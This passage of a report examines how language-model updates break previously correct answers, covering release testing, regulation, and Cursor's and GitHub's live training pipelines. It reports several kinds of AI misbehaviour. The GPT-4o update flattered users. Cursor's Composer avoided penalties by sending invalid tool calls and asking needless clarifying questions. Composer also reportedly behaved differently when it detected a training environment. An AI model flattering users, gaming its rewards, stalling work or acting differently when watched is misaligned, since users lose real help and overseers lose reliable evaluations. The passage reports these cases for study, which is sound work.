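Shadow running applies the same idea to live queries. The old version keeps answering users while the new one answers the same queries in the background. The developer records the new answers but nobody acts on them, so a wrong dose cannot reach a patient. Zhou recommends shadow running for high-risk uses but gives no figures for how many faults it finds. The method roughly doubles the computation while it runs. It is also harder to use with agents that take actions, because two versions cannot both send the same email.

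### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users first. If 1% of a million daily queries go to the new version, a fault in one query in 1,000 affects about 10 answers on the first day instead of 1,000. Someone still has to notice those 10. Zhou recommends setting the stopping criteria in advance, so that nobody has to decide during the release how serious a fault must be to stop it.

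If the new version turns out to be faulty, a rollback returns users to the old one. The hospital would again get correct doses for the second blood thinner, but it would lose the new guideline for the first. The vendor would have to supply that guideline another way, such as through retrieval, until it had a better update.

A rollback is possible only while the old version remains available. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the model's retirement from ChatGPT while its replacement, GPT-6.2, was still rolling out, and that some users considered GPT-6.2 worse.

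### Can a developer predict which answers will break?

Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that could identify broken answers without testing every one. They compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on six benchmarks: two of multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), and two of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP). The table gives the negative flip rates as percentages.

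| Version change | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

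The average score rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. For example, Qwen 3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen 2.5 on the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions. It corrected about 428 of Qwen 2.5's wrong answers, but gave wrong answers to about 365 questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly. Llama 3.1 got 29% of its predecessor's correct answers on MMLU-Pro wrong, about the same share as in the relevance judgements that Yu and colleagues studied.

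Some flips are clear mistakes. In one GSM8K problem, a teacher gives five dance classes every weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen 3 counted only one class per weekday, so it calculated weekly earnings of $2,925 instead of $7,425.

Other flips may only be changed guesses. GPQA questions have four options, and the models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Under the correction for chance that Harmon and colleagues proposed, guessing could account for all of Qwen 3's losses on GPQA, but for less than a third of its losses on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. The highest rate in the table, 55.2%, is based on few problems, because the old Mistral model had solved only 449 of the 5,000 MATH problems.

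A sixth pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, is a boundary case. Llama 3 scored 29 points higher on average, so Llama 2 had few correct answers that the newer model could lose. The two models also divide text into tokens differently, so Sheng and Lu could not reliably compare their probabilities token by token.

Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs. The simplest is the new model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log-probability of its tokens. Other signals compare the two versions, for instance by how differently they score the same answer (likelihood drift) or how far their next-token probabilities diverge. They rated each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen broken answer as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

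No signal worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence scored 0.82–0.85 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.57–0.68 on MATH. Adding likelihood drift improved the MATH predictions by 0.055–0.079 for three of the five main pairs and made almost no difference for the other two. On HumanEval, it improved the prediction by 0.215 for Gemma and worsened it by 0.112 for Mistral, but the HumanEval results are unreliable because each pair had only 10 to 17 broken answers. Combining several comparisons of the two versions rarely did better than using the best single comparison.

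A developer also cannot rely on checking only the questions that the old model found hard. The old model's low confidence was a good warning sign on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 0.74–0.84, but it scored only 0.44–0.64 on HumanEval.

On multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu also measured how far the two versions' probabilities for the options diverged, a signal that seems more useful than their conclusion suggests. On MMLU-Pro, it predicted broken answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.94–1.00. They set it aside because it is so closely tied to whether the answer changed, and if the old answer was right, any different answer must be wrong.

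In real use, nobody knows in advance which old answers were right, and a changed answer could be a correction. When the researchers included all the questions, the signal's AUROC on MMLU-Pro fell to 0.67–0.77, which was still better than the 0.59–0.63 for the new model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, a developer with limited time to check answers should probably start with those whose probabilities changed most.

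### Sending risky queries back to the old version

Sheng and Lu also tried keeping both versions in use, sending the 10% of queries that looked riskiest to the old model and the rest to the new one. The table shows the share of broken answers this repaired, first when they chose the queries by comparing the two versions and then when they chose them by the new model's confidence. The last column shows how much the first method changed accuracy, in percentage points.

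| Version change and test | Repaired by comparing versions | Repaired by confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 |

Choosing queries at random would have repaired about 10%. Overall accuracy hardly improved because the old model also got some queries wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. The only clear gain was for Gemma, and it was about three answers out of 164. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a real service would probably do worse.

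Comparing versions is also expensive, since both models have to process every query. It requires detailed token probabilities, which hosted models do not normally provide. The signals may be more useful before release, when a vendor could rank replayed conversations by risk and have an expert read the riskiest first, without paying to run two models for every user.

### Training for compatibility with the old version

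A developer can also train the new version to break fewer answers in the first place. Sheng and Lu cite Echterhoff and colleagues, who in 2024 trained an adapter to make a new model more compatible with its predecessor. Earlier work on image recognition pursued the same aim. A simple form of compatibility training adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the correct answers + λ × divergence from the old version on examples it got right

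The second term is distillation from the old version, and λ sets its strength. Restricting it to examples that the old version got right keeps the new version from learning the old one's mistakes. As with replay, the developer must also leave out answers that are no longer correct.

Compatibility training may reduce how much an update improves the model. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, one candidate fixes 80 answers and breaks 50, while a candidate with compatibility training fixes 60 and breaks 35. The first has a net gain of 30 correct answers and the second 25, but a business whose software depends on the old answers might still prefer the second because it breaks fewer of them.

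The developer also needs to keep the examples used for this training out of the regression suite. A model trained on the test questions could pass the suite even if it now gets similar questions wrong that users depend on it to answer correctly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later, it explained how the update had passed its tests in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

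OpenAI's standard evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

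Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. These impressions were OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later concluded that this was the wrong decision.

This failure came from the training signal, not from catastrophic interference, and OpenAI did not report that the model had lost any facts. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

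The case is still relevant to interference because it shows how a test before release can miss damage if it uses the same measure as the training. The A/B test also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training makes a model better at winning approval, a test of approval will probably show an improvement, even if the answers have become worse in other ways. The hospital's vendor would face the same problem if it used doctors' ratings both to train the assistant and to decide whether to release it.

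OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days, even though the company still had the old one and controlled all the servers.

Within days of the failure, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. Deployment Simulation suggests that OpenAI has since broadened its testing, but a strange habit still spread through several later models.

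### Failures that passed the tests in 2026

That habit was mentioning goblins often, and no evaluation failed because of it. OpenAI first measured it after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was too familiar and a safety researcher asked that the investigation include "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

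OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins only in answers with the "Nerdy" personality, but during training they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. A test limited to the personality that OpenAI was trying to change would have missed this spread. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to suppress the goblins.

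Anthropic had two failures in Claude Code that did not involve the weights. One was an instruction that limited final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. It passed several weeks of internal testing before Anthropic released it on 16 April 2026. While investigating complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed the 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

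The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a test using a fresh conversation could not have found it. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

Anthropic has since said that it will run a broad suite of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and that more of its staff will use the same version as the public. It also plans longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

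A broader suite would have caught the faulty instruction, and a test that left a session idle might have caught the bug. Nobody would have thought to test for goblins, but a program could have found them by giving both versions the same prompts and listing the words whose frequency changed most. The hospital's vendor could similarly ask both versions for the dose of every drug the hospital uses and send each difference to a pharmacist. Those differences would include the second blood thinner even if nobody had suspected it.

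## What do regulators require before an updated model is used?

Most businesses can update a language model without asking a regulator. Medical devices are the main exception. In the United States, regulators can approve a manufacturer's planned changes to a device in advance, and the European Union has a similar rule that does not apply yet. American bank regulators revised their guidance on models in 2026 but excluded generative AI. These rules mostly place responsibility on the company that sells or uses a product, even if another company controls the language model inside it.

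### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

With some exceptions, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose or treat disease. The maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan in an application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying each time.

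The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. The table's last column applies them to the invented hospital assistant, assuming it counts as a device.

| Part | What the maker provides | Example for the hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it and how often updates will happen | Retrain on new answers when a named medical body changes the dose of a listed drug |
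| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain, test and release the update, with pass marks set in advance | Test the dose of every listed drug, then tell doctors what changed |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together | Retraining might change the dose of a similar drug, so the protocol tests for this |

Under the protocol, the maker has to test the intended improvement and check, on data kept away from the developers, that the device still meets any other specification the change might affect. If the device fails because of the change, the maker records the failure and does not release the update.

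The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Comparison with the original can reveal small losses that add up over many updates. If ten updates each lowered performance by one percentage point, each might look acceptable compared with the previous version, but the total loss would be ten points.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker wants fewer false alarms, but must also show that the software detects real emergencies almost as well as before, within a margin set in advance. Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 points, so the limit is 87%. A new version that detects 89% of 1,000 test emergencies passes, because the 95% confidence interval extends down only to 87.1%. If the maker tests only 200 emergencies, the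 interval extends down to 84.7% and the same score fails. A small test therefore makes it harder for the maker to pass, whereas in an ordinary test for a difference it makes a loss easier to miss.

This protects only what the maker has specified. If the hospital's vendor promised only that the score on the general medical exam would not fall by more than 3 points, the faulty update would pass, since it barely changed that score. The FDA also suggests that makers consider rerunning past patients' data on the new version and telling patients about clinically important differences. Rerunning the data could reveal answers that the update broke but an average score hides.

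A plan also has to be narrow. The FDA recommends limiting it to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, and expects most changes to a device's approved uses to need a new application. In another FDA example, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The maker then needs a new application, even though the plan included the retraining. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal.

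The hospital's vendor might struggle to write a plan that meets these conditions, because it cannot describe a guideline that nobody has written yet. The vendor could describe the type of change, as in the table, but the FDA might find that too broad. The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates, and says it may help if makers set clear limits on what those updates can change.

### A language-model product with a change control plan

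At least one product that uses language models, UpDoc, has an authorised change control plan. The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025, and the clearance letter covers the plan. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions based on a treatment plan from their healthcare provider. McGuireWoods reports that the company describes UpDoc as the first medical software with patient-facing language models.

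The clearance does not show that UpDoc has yet changed its language model under the plan. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc as a conversational system around a fixed protocol. This design should limit the harm from a bad update. A damaged model might misinterpret a patient's blood sugar reading, but it should not be able to create a new dosing rule.

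MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA's records on UpDoc seem to contradict this, unless MedTech Dive means only devices in which the generative model makes the medical decision.

The FDA has not yet written specific rules for such products. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions, one of which concerns changes made by the developer of the underlying model. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Comments closed on 19 October, and patients, healthcare providers and companies had sent hundreds, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

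### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. Before a system is sold, its provider, usually the company that puts it on the market, must assess whether the system meets these requirements. In some cases an outside body does the assessment.

If a system keeps learning after sale, Article 15(4) of the Act requires its provider to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of a feedback loop, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if the hospital assistant learned from notes that doctors had written with its help, a wrong dose it had suggested could become training data. Catastrophic interference can occur without a feedback loop, so Article 15(1) is more relevant. It requires appropriate and consistent accuracy throughout a system's life.

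Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's change control plan, but providers of many high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, do their own assessments, so no outside reviewer needs to approve the planned changes.

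These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, as Leaseurope reports. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. The amendments mainly adjust deadlines and keep the Act's risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Under Article 111, systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so some providers may put off large updates, including useful ones.

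Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had separate duties since August 2025. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it keep their documentation up to date for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. For the most capable models, they also reassess severe risks when a change materially undermines their earlier case that the model was safe enough. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the reassessment before releasing the updated model.

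The severe risks include help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks, but not a wrong dose of a blood thinner. A developer could therefore follow the code fully without checking for the damage that hospital staff would worry about.

### Bank models

On 17 April 2026, three American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that banks generally validate a model before first use by checking that it performs as expected and finding its limits. It also recommends that they monitor the model once it is in use and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The same principles apply to models that banks buy, even if the vendor withholds the code and data.

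A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical model of loan defaults but not a language model that summarises loan applications. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks' general risk-management duties still apply to generative AI. The regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of it, and in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. The guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

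A bank could apply the same principles to its language model voluntarily, but comparing outputs with outcomes can be slow. If an update made the model misread applicants' incomes, the resulting defaults might take years to appear. Checking a sample of the model's summaries against the original documents would reveal the problem much sooner.

### When the provider changes the model

These rules work best when a known company makes a documented change on a known date. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rules require new checks after a design change, but generative AI may change continuously or perform differently without a distinct modification.

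Suppose the hospital's vendor builds its assistant on a hosted model, and the provider replaces that model under the same name. The device has then changed without any action by the vendor. The vendor's change control plan covers its own retraining, but not the provider's. If the new model could significantly affect safety, the vendor would probably need a new application before using it, but doctors are already receiving its answers. The EU's definition of a substantial modification does not depend on who made the change, so the vendor might also need a new assessment there once the duties apply.

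The vendor first has to notice that the model has changed. Release notes may help, but the vendor cannot confirm for itself which model answered a request. Innolitics suggested to the FDA in 2024 that device makers could rerun a performance test every night. This could reveal a change within a day if the test includes questions that the change affects.

A contract that fixes the model version would prevent unexpected changes until the provider retires that version. Kim found that providers can give as little as 60 days' notice of retirement. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, from 29 September to 23 December 2025, so a vendor with 60 days' notice could run out of time even if it applied on the first day, before testing the replacement. However, UpDoc was a new device, and the FDA might review a change to an existing one faster. The vendor could instead run an open-weight model on its own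 servers, where the weights change only when the vendor changes them.

The FDA's discussion paper also raises the possibility that a model developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, including promises to give notice of updates. Device makers could then refer to that file in their applications. The paper acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose such information.

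Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for how generative AI medical devices perform, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That seems reasonable for faults that a hospital cannot see, but it does not settle how to divide responsibility between the model's provider, which knows what changed, and the device's vendor, which knows how doctors use the device.

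When a bank connects a hosted model directly to its own loan process, there is no device maker between the bank and the model's provider, so the bank itself has to detect any change to the model. The guidance on monitoring vendors' models does not formally cover this model.

### Prior approval and useful corrections

The main argument for prior approval is that a vendor benefits from releasing an update, while patients suffer from its mistakes. Prior approval makes the vendor commit to a pass mark for each test before it sees the results. OpenAI had not committed to a pass mark for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update. An outside reviewer might also ask the hospital's vendor which similar drugs it had tested.

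But keeping the old model in use can be dangerous too. If updating the model with the new blood thinner guideline required a separate application that took 85 days, a hospital that asked about the drug 50 times a week would get about 600 answers with the old dose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

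Innolitics wants the FDA to require less evidence before sale and more monitoring afterwards, because a study before release tests only one version on one group of patients. The FDA is considering this change, though Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to accept it in practice. Innolitics sells services to device makers, who would save money under the change, and it gives no figures to show that patients would be safer. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, but only after the device has given someone a wrong answer.

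A change control plan avoids much of the delay, because the FDA approves the tests once and the maker can then release each planned update as soon as it passes them. The plan is less useful for an urgent, unplanned correction. The quickest remedy may then be to return to an earlier authorised version, and the FDA suggests that makers consider in advance when they would do this.

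## How well do benchmark results predict what happens in real update pipelines?

Benchmarks probably overstate how fast a busy product loses the skills its users need every day, and probably understate the harm from unreliable feedback and very long series of updates. Both errors are hard to measure because companies that train on live use have published what their updates gained but little about what they lost. Some of the fullest accounts come from two makers of programming tools, Cursor and GitHub.

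### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's programming model, Composer, edits files and runs commands for the user. In March 2026 the company described how it trains Composer on users' responses by reinforcement learning. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the loop can produce a new checkpoint as often as every five hours:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of interaction.
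2. A data pipeline turns those responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on its evaluation suites, including one called CursorBench, and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live and the cycle starts again.

The short cycle keeps training almost fully on-policy, which limited forgetting in the much smaller models that Shenfeld and colleagues tested. Cursor chose it for a different reason: training on an older model's answers makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

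In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and do not say whether these changes are relative. If they are, an edit survival rate of 80%, for example, would have risen to about 81.8%.

The published results don't include a measure of which older skills the model kept or lost, the threshold for a "significant" regression, or the number of checkpoints that failed the check. The A/B results are too coarse to reveal the loss of a rarely used skill. Suppose one edit in 1,000 is in Fortran, and an update halves the share of those edits that users keep. The overall share would fall by only about 0.05%, far less than the 2.28% gain.

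Tests on simulated tasks may also miss some problems. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake, and behaves differently in training than in production. If it can also detect an evaluation, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave with users.

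### Two ways Composer avoided bad scores

Composer learned two ways to exploit its live rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Suppose a correct edit gets a reward of 1, a failed edit gets −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. Trying the task has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call brings neither reward nor penalty. Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

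Composer's second trick was to ask needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from its edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Without a fix, Composer would have edited far less often. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

Neither trick is catastrophic interference, since the rewards favoured the new behaviour. But a user would see that the model had stopped doing something it used to do, and a forgetting rate measured on editing tasks would rise as it would with interference.

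Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in live training because real users object to tricks that a benchmark would accept, so each trick serves as a bug report. This argument holds for faults that users notice and dislike, but it did not hold for the GPT-4o update, which users had rated well before OpenAI had to roll it back.

### Cursor Tab and GitHub Copilot

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, has an even shorter cycle. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. A simplified version of its reward gives 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. With a probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

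0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best when it shows only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of typing, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Most of the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. Learning when not to show a suggestion probably requires much less change to a model than learning a new programming language, so Tab's success is weak evidence that frequent updates can add knowledge safely.

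GitHub's work on its Copilot assistant is closer to the methods that researchers test. Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) explains how GitHub replaced three models with one. One of the old models completed text at the cursor, another suggested edits nearby, and the third suggested edits further away. Together these features had served 61 billion requests in 90 days.

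GitHub first combined the two editing models, then added completions. According to the second part of Visual Studio Code's account, engineers distilled some of the training examples from the old completions model and filtered them with another language model. They also kept the multi-edit data from the previous stage and adjusted how much of each kind of data to include. This combines a form of replay with distillation in a product with millions of users.

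Some candidate models offered too few completions or jumped away from the user's cursor too readily. The final model still showed a smaller proportion of completions than the earlier setup, but measured user satisfaction improved. A benchmark that treated the old behaviour as correct would have counted some of those changes as forgetting.

GitHub trains many more versions of its model for suggesting edits than it releases. It describes training dozens of candidates a month and putting each through targeted tests, use by its own staff, and A/B experiments. Elsewhere, GitHub reports having more than 4,000 offline tests for Copilot. That many tests can cover many separate risks, but they don't measure how often an update breaks an answer that no test covers.

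### Where benchmarks and pipelines differ

*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by Huawei researchers, points out that research usually follows one model through a fixed sequence of tasks. In industry, developers build specialised models from a base model and may have to update them whenever the base changes. The differences below affect how well benchmark results predict what happens in production.

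| Feature | Typical benchmark | Live pipeline | Likely error in the benchmark's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task boundaries | Marked | Many tasks mixed together | Too hopeful about methods that need boundaries |
| Training data | Each task appears once | Old subjects keep returning | Too gloomy about common skills |
| Number of updates | A few to about a hundred | Possibly hundreds or thousands | Too hopeful, if losses add up |
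| Model size | Mostly under 15 billion weights | Up to a trillion or more | Probably too gloomy |
| Main limit on replay | Number of stored examples | Computation and time | Too gloomy where a company has kept its data |
| Feedback | Correct labels | Noisy, delayed and sometimes dishonest | Too hopeful |
| Training after the update | None | Often several more stages | Could be either |

Methods that penalize changes to important weights usually need a clear end to each task. Five hours of traffic at Cursor might mix Python, databases and web design. An operator could treat each checkpoint as a task boundary, but that boundary would not separate one skill from another.

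The same mixture helps the model retain common skills, because people who write Python keep writing it from day to day. The overlap between web crawls had a similar effect in the study by Öncel and colleagues. With enough traffic, this protection extends to fairly rare subjects. If one Tab request in 100,000 involved a particular language, Tab would still get 4,000 of those requests a day. The hospital's assistant gets only 40 questions a week about the second blood thinner, so a benchmark with separate tasks may be a realistic guide for its vendor.

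Large products also use much larger models than most benchmarks do. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Larger models usually forgot less in the tests by Harmon and colleagues, but size helped only slightly in *TiC-LM*, so even a trillion weights may not protect a model from forgetting.

Many researchers limit how many old examples a method may store, sometimes to 50 per task. That limit is realistic only for companies that have to delete their old data. For a company that already holds the data, storage is cheap, and replay mainly adds training time. If half of each Cursor batch were old sessions, the training step would either take twice as long or use half as much new feedback.

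Training after an update can lower scores further, as instruction tuning may have done for OLMo2 7B, or restore answers that seemed lost. A benchmark run before that training tests a version of the model that customers may never use.

Most of these differences suggest that a company with a huge model, varied traffic and its own old data will see less forgetting than benchmarks show. A small vendor that fine-tunes an open model on one subject gets little of that benefit, and both face problems from bad feedback and long series of updates.

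### A small loss repeated 1,750 times

A loss too small to notice in one update could become serious over a year. Suppose each update destroys 0.1% of the old answers that remain, and none of them ever come back. A year of updates at five-hour intervals is about 1,750 updates, which would leave:

0.999^1,750 = 0.17, or 17% of the old answers

This calculation doesn't use measurements from Cursor or any other product, but it shows why it is useful to compare each version with the original, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. If the first checkpoint answered 1,000 old questions correctly, one update would make about one answer wrong, which a release gate would treat as noise. After 50 updates, about 49 answers would be wrong.

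Replay breaks the assumption that lost answers never return. Suppose each update still destroys 0.1% of the remaining answers, but replay also restores 1% of the missing ones. The losses and recoveries balance when:

share remaining = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) = 91%

The share would then stay near 91% however many updates followed. The operator can also stop the decline by checking repeatedly and, whenever the total loss reaches a limit, returning to an earlier checkpoint or adding the missing examples. Even without these safeguards, the rate of loss might change. It could fall if the most fragile answers disappear first, or rise if later updates do more damage than early ones.

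Few studies have tested long series of updates. *Continual Learning Bench* has only tens of problems in each task. The *TiC-LM* model went through 113 monthly updates, and when half the text in each was old, it ended up almost as good as a model trained from scratch. That is encouraging, but each update was a large batch of ordinary web text, whereas a production update might be a few hours of user ratings.

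Cursor's own series of updates may be much shorter than a year. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on the same open model as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which suggests that it returned to the original checkpoint instead of continuing from Composer 2's last live update. One update every five hours for two months would be about 290 updates, which would leave 75% of the old answers under the 0.1% assumption.

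The March account of the product may also be out of date. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor by July. Cursor says that a later model, Grok 4.7, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, uses a larger base than its predecessor. On 30 November, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Cursor had become Grok Build.

### Can a model lose its ability to learn?

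Repeated updates might also make a model harder to teach, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A model could forget nothing and still need 300 training steps to learn a new software library when it once needed 100. A developer might respond with larger updates, which would do more damage to old knowledge.

Jiang and colleagues argue that industry faces three challenges. The one they rank first is that developers build base models to score well on release and rarely consider how easily others can retrain them. The second is that the specialised skills a company has trained into a model do not transfer automatically to a new base model. The company can stay on the old base and miss the improvements, or move and pay to rebuild the skills, at the risk of new negative flips. The third is that real updates have to work with limited data and computation, and with feedback that is late or wrong.

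The Huawei researchers do not measure loss of plasticity in any of the industrial models they survey, though their concerns are plausible and they are well placed to know about industrial practice. There is also some evidence against these concerns. The *TiC-LM* models that trained only on new text still fitted the newest month slightly better, on average, than a model trained on all the months together. However, this average could hide a decline near the end of the series.

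A commercial example also suggests that a heavily trained model can still improve with further training. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) describe how the company Cognition trained a programming model from a Kimi K2.7 base that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The new model scored 42.3% on Cognition's FrontierCode test, compared with 30.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code, and 81.5% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 72.7%. Pan and colleagues see this as a challenge to the idea that such training soon stops producing gains. However, both results are from programming tests and were reported by the company selling the model, and one further round of training is very different from hundreds of small updates.

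The survey also examined public documents for 22 specialised models in programming, cybersecurity, healthcare, finance and law. Counting the entries in its results gives:

| Safeguard | Central to the model's training | Some evidence of use | No public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with attention to long-term reliability | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Established continual learning methods, such as replay | 3 | 12 | 7 |
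| Transfer of skills to a new base model | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| Training settings that adjust automatically | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| Protection of the ability to keep learning | 0 | 1 | 21 |

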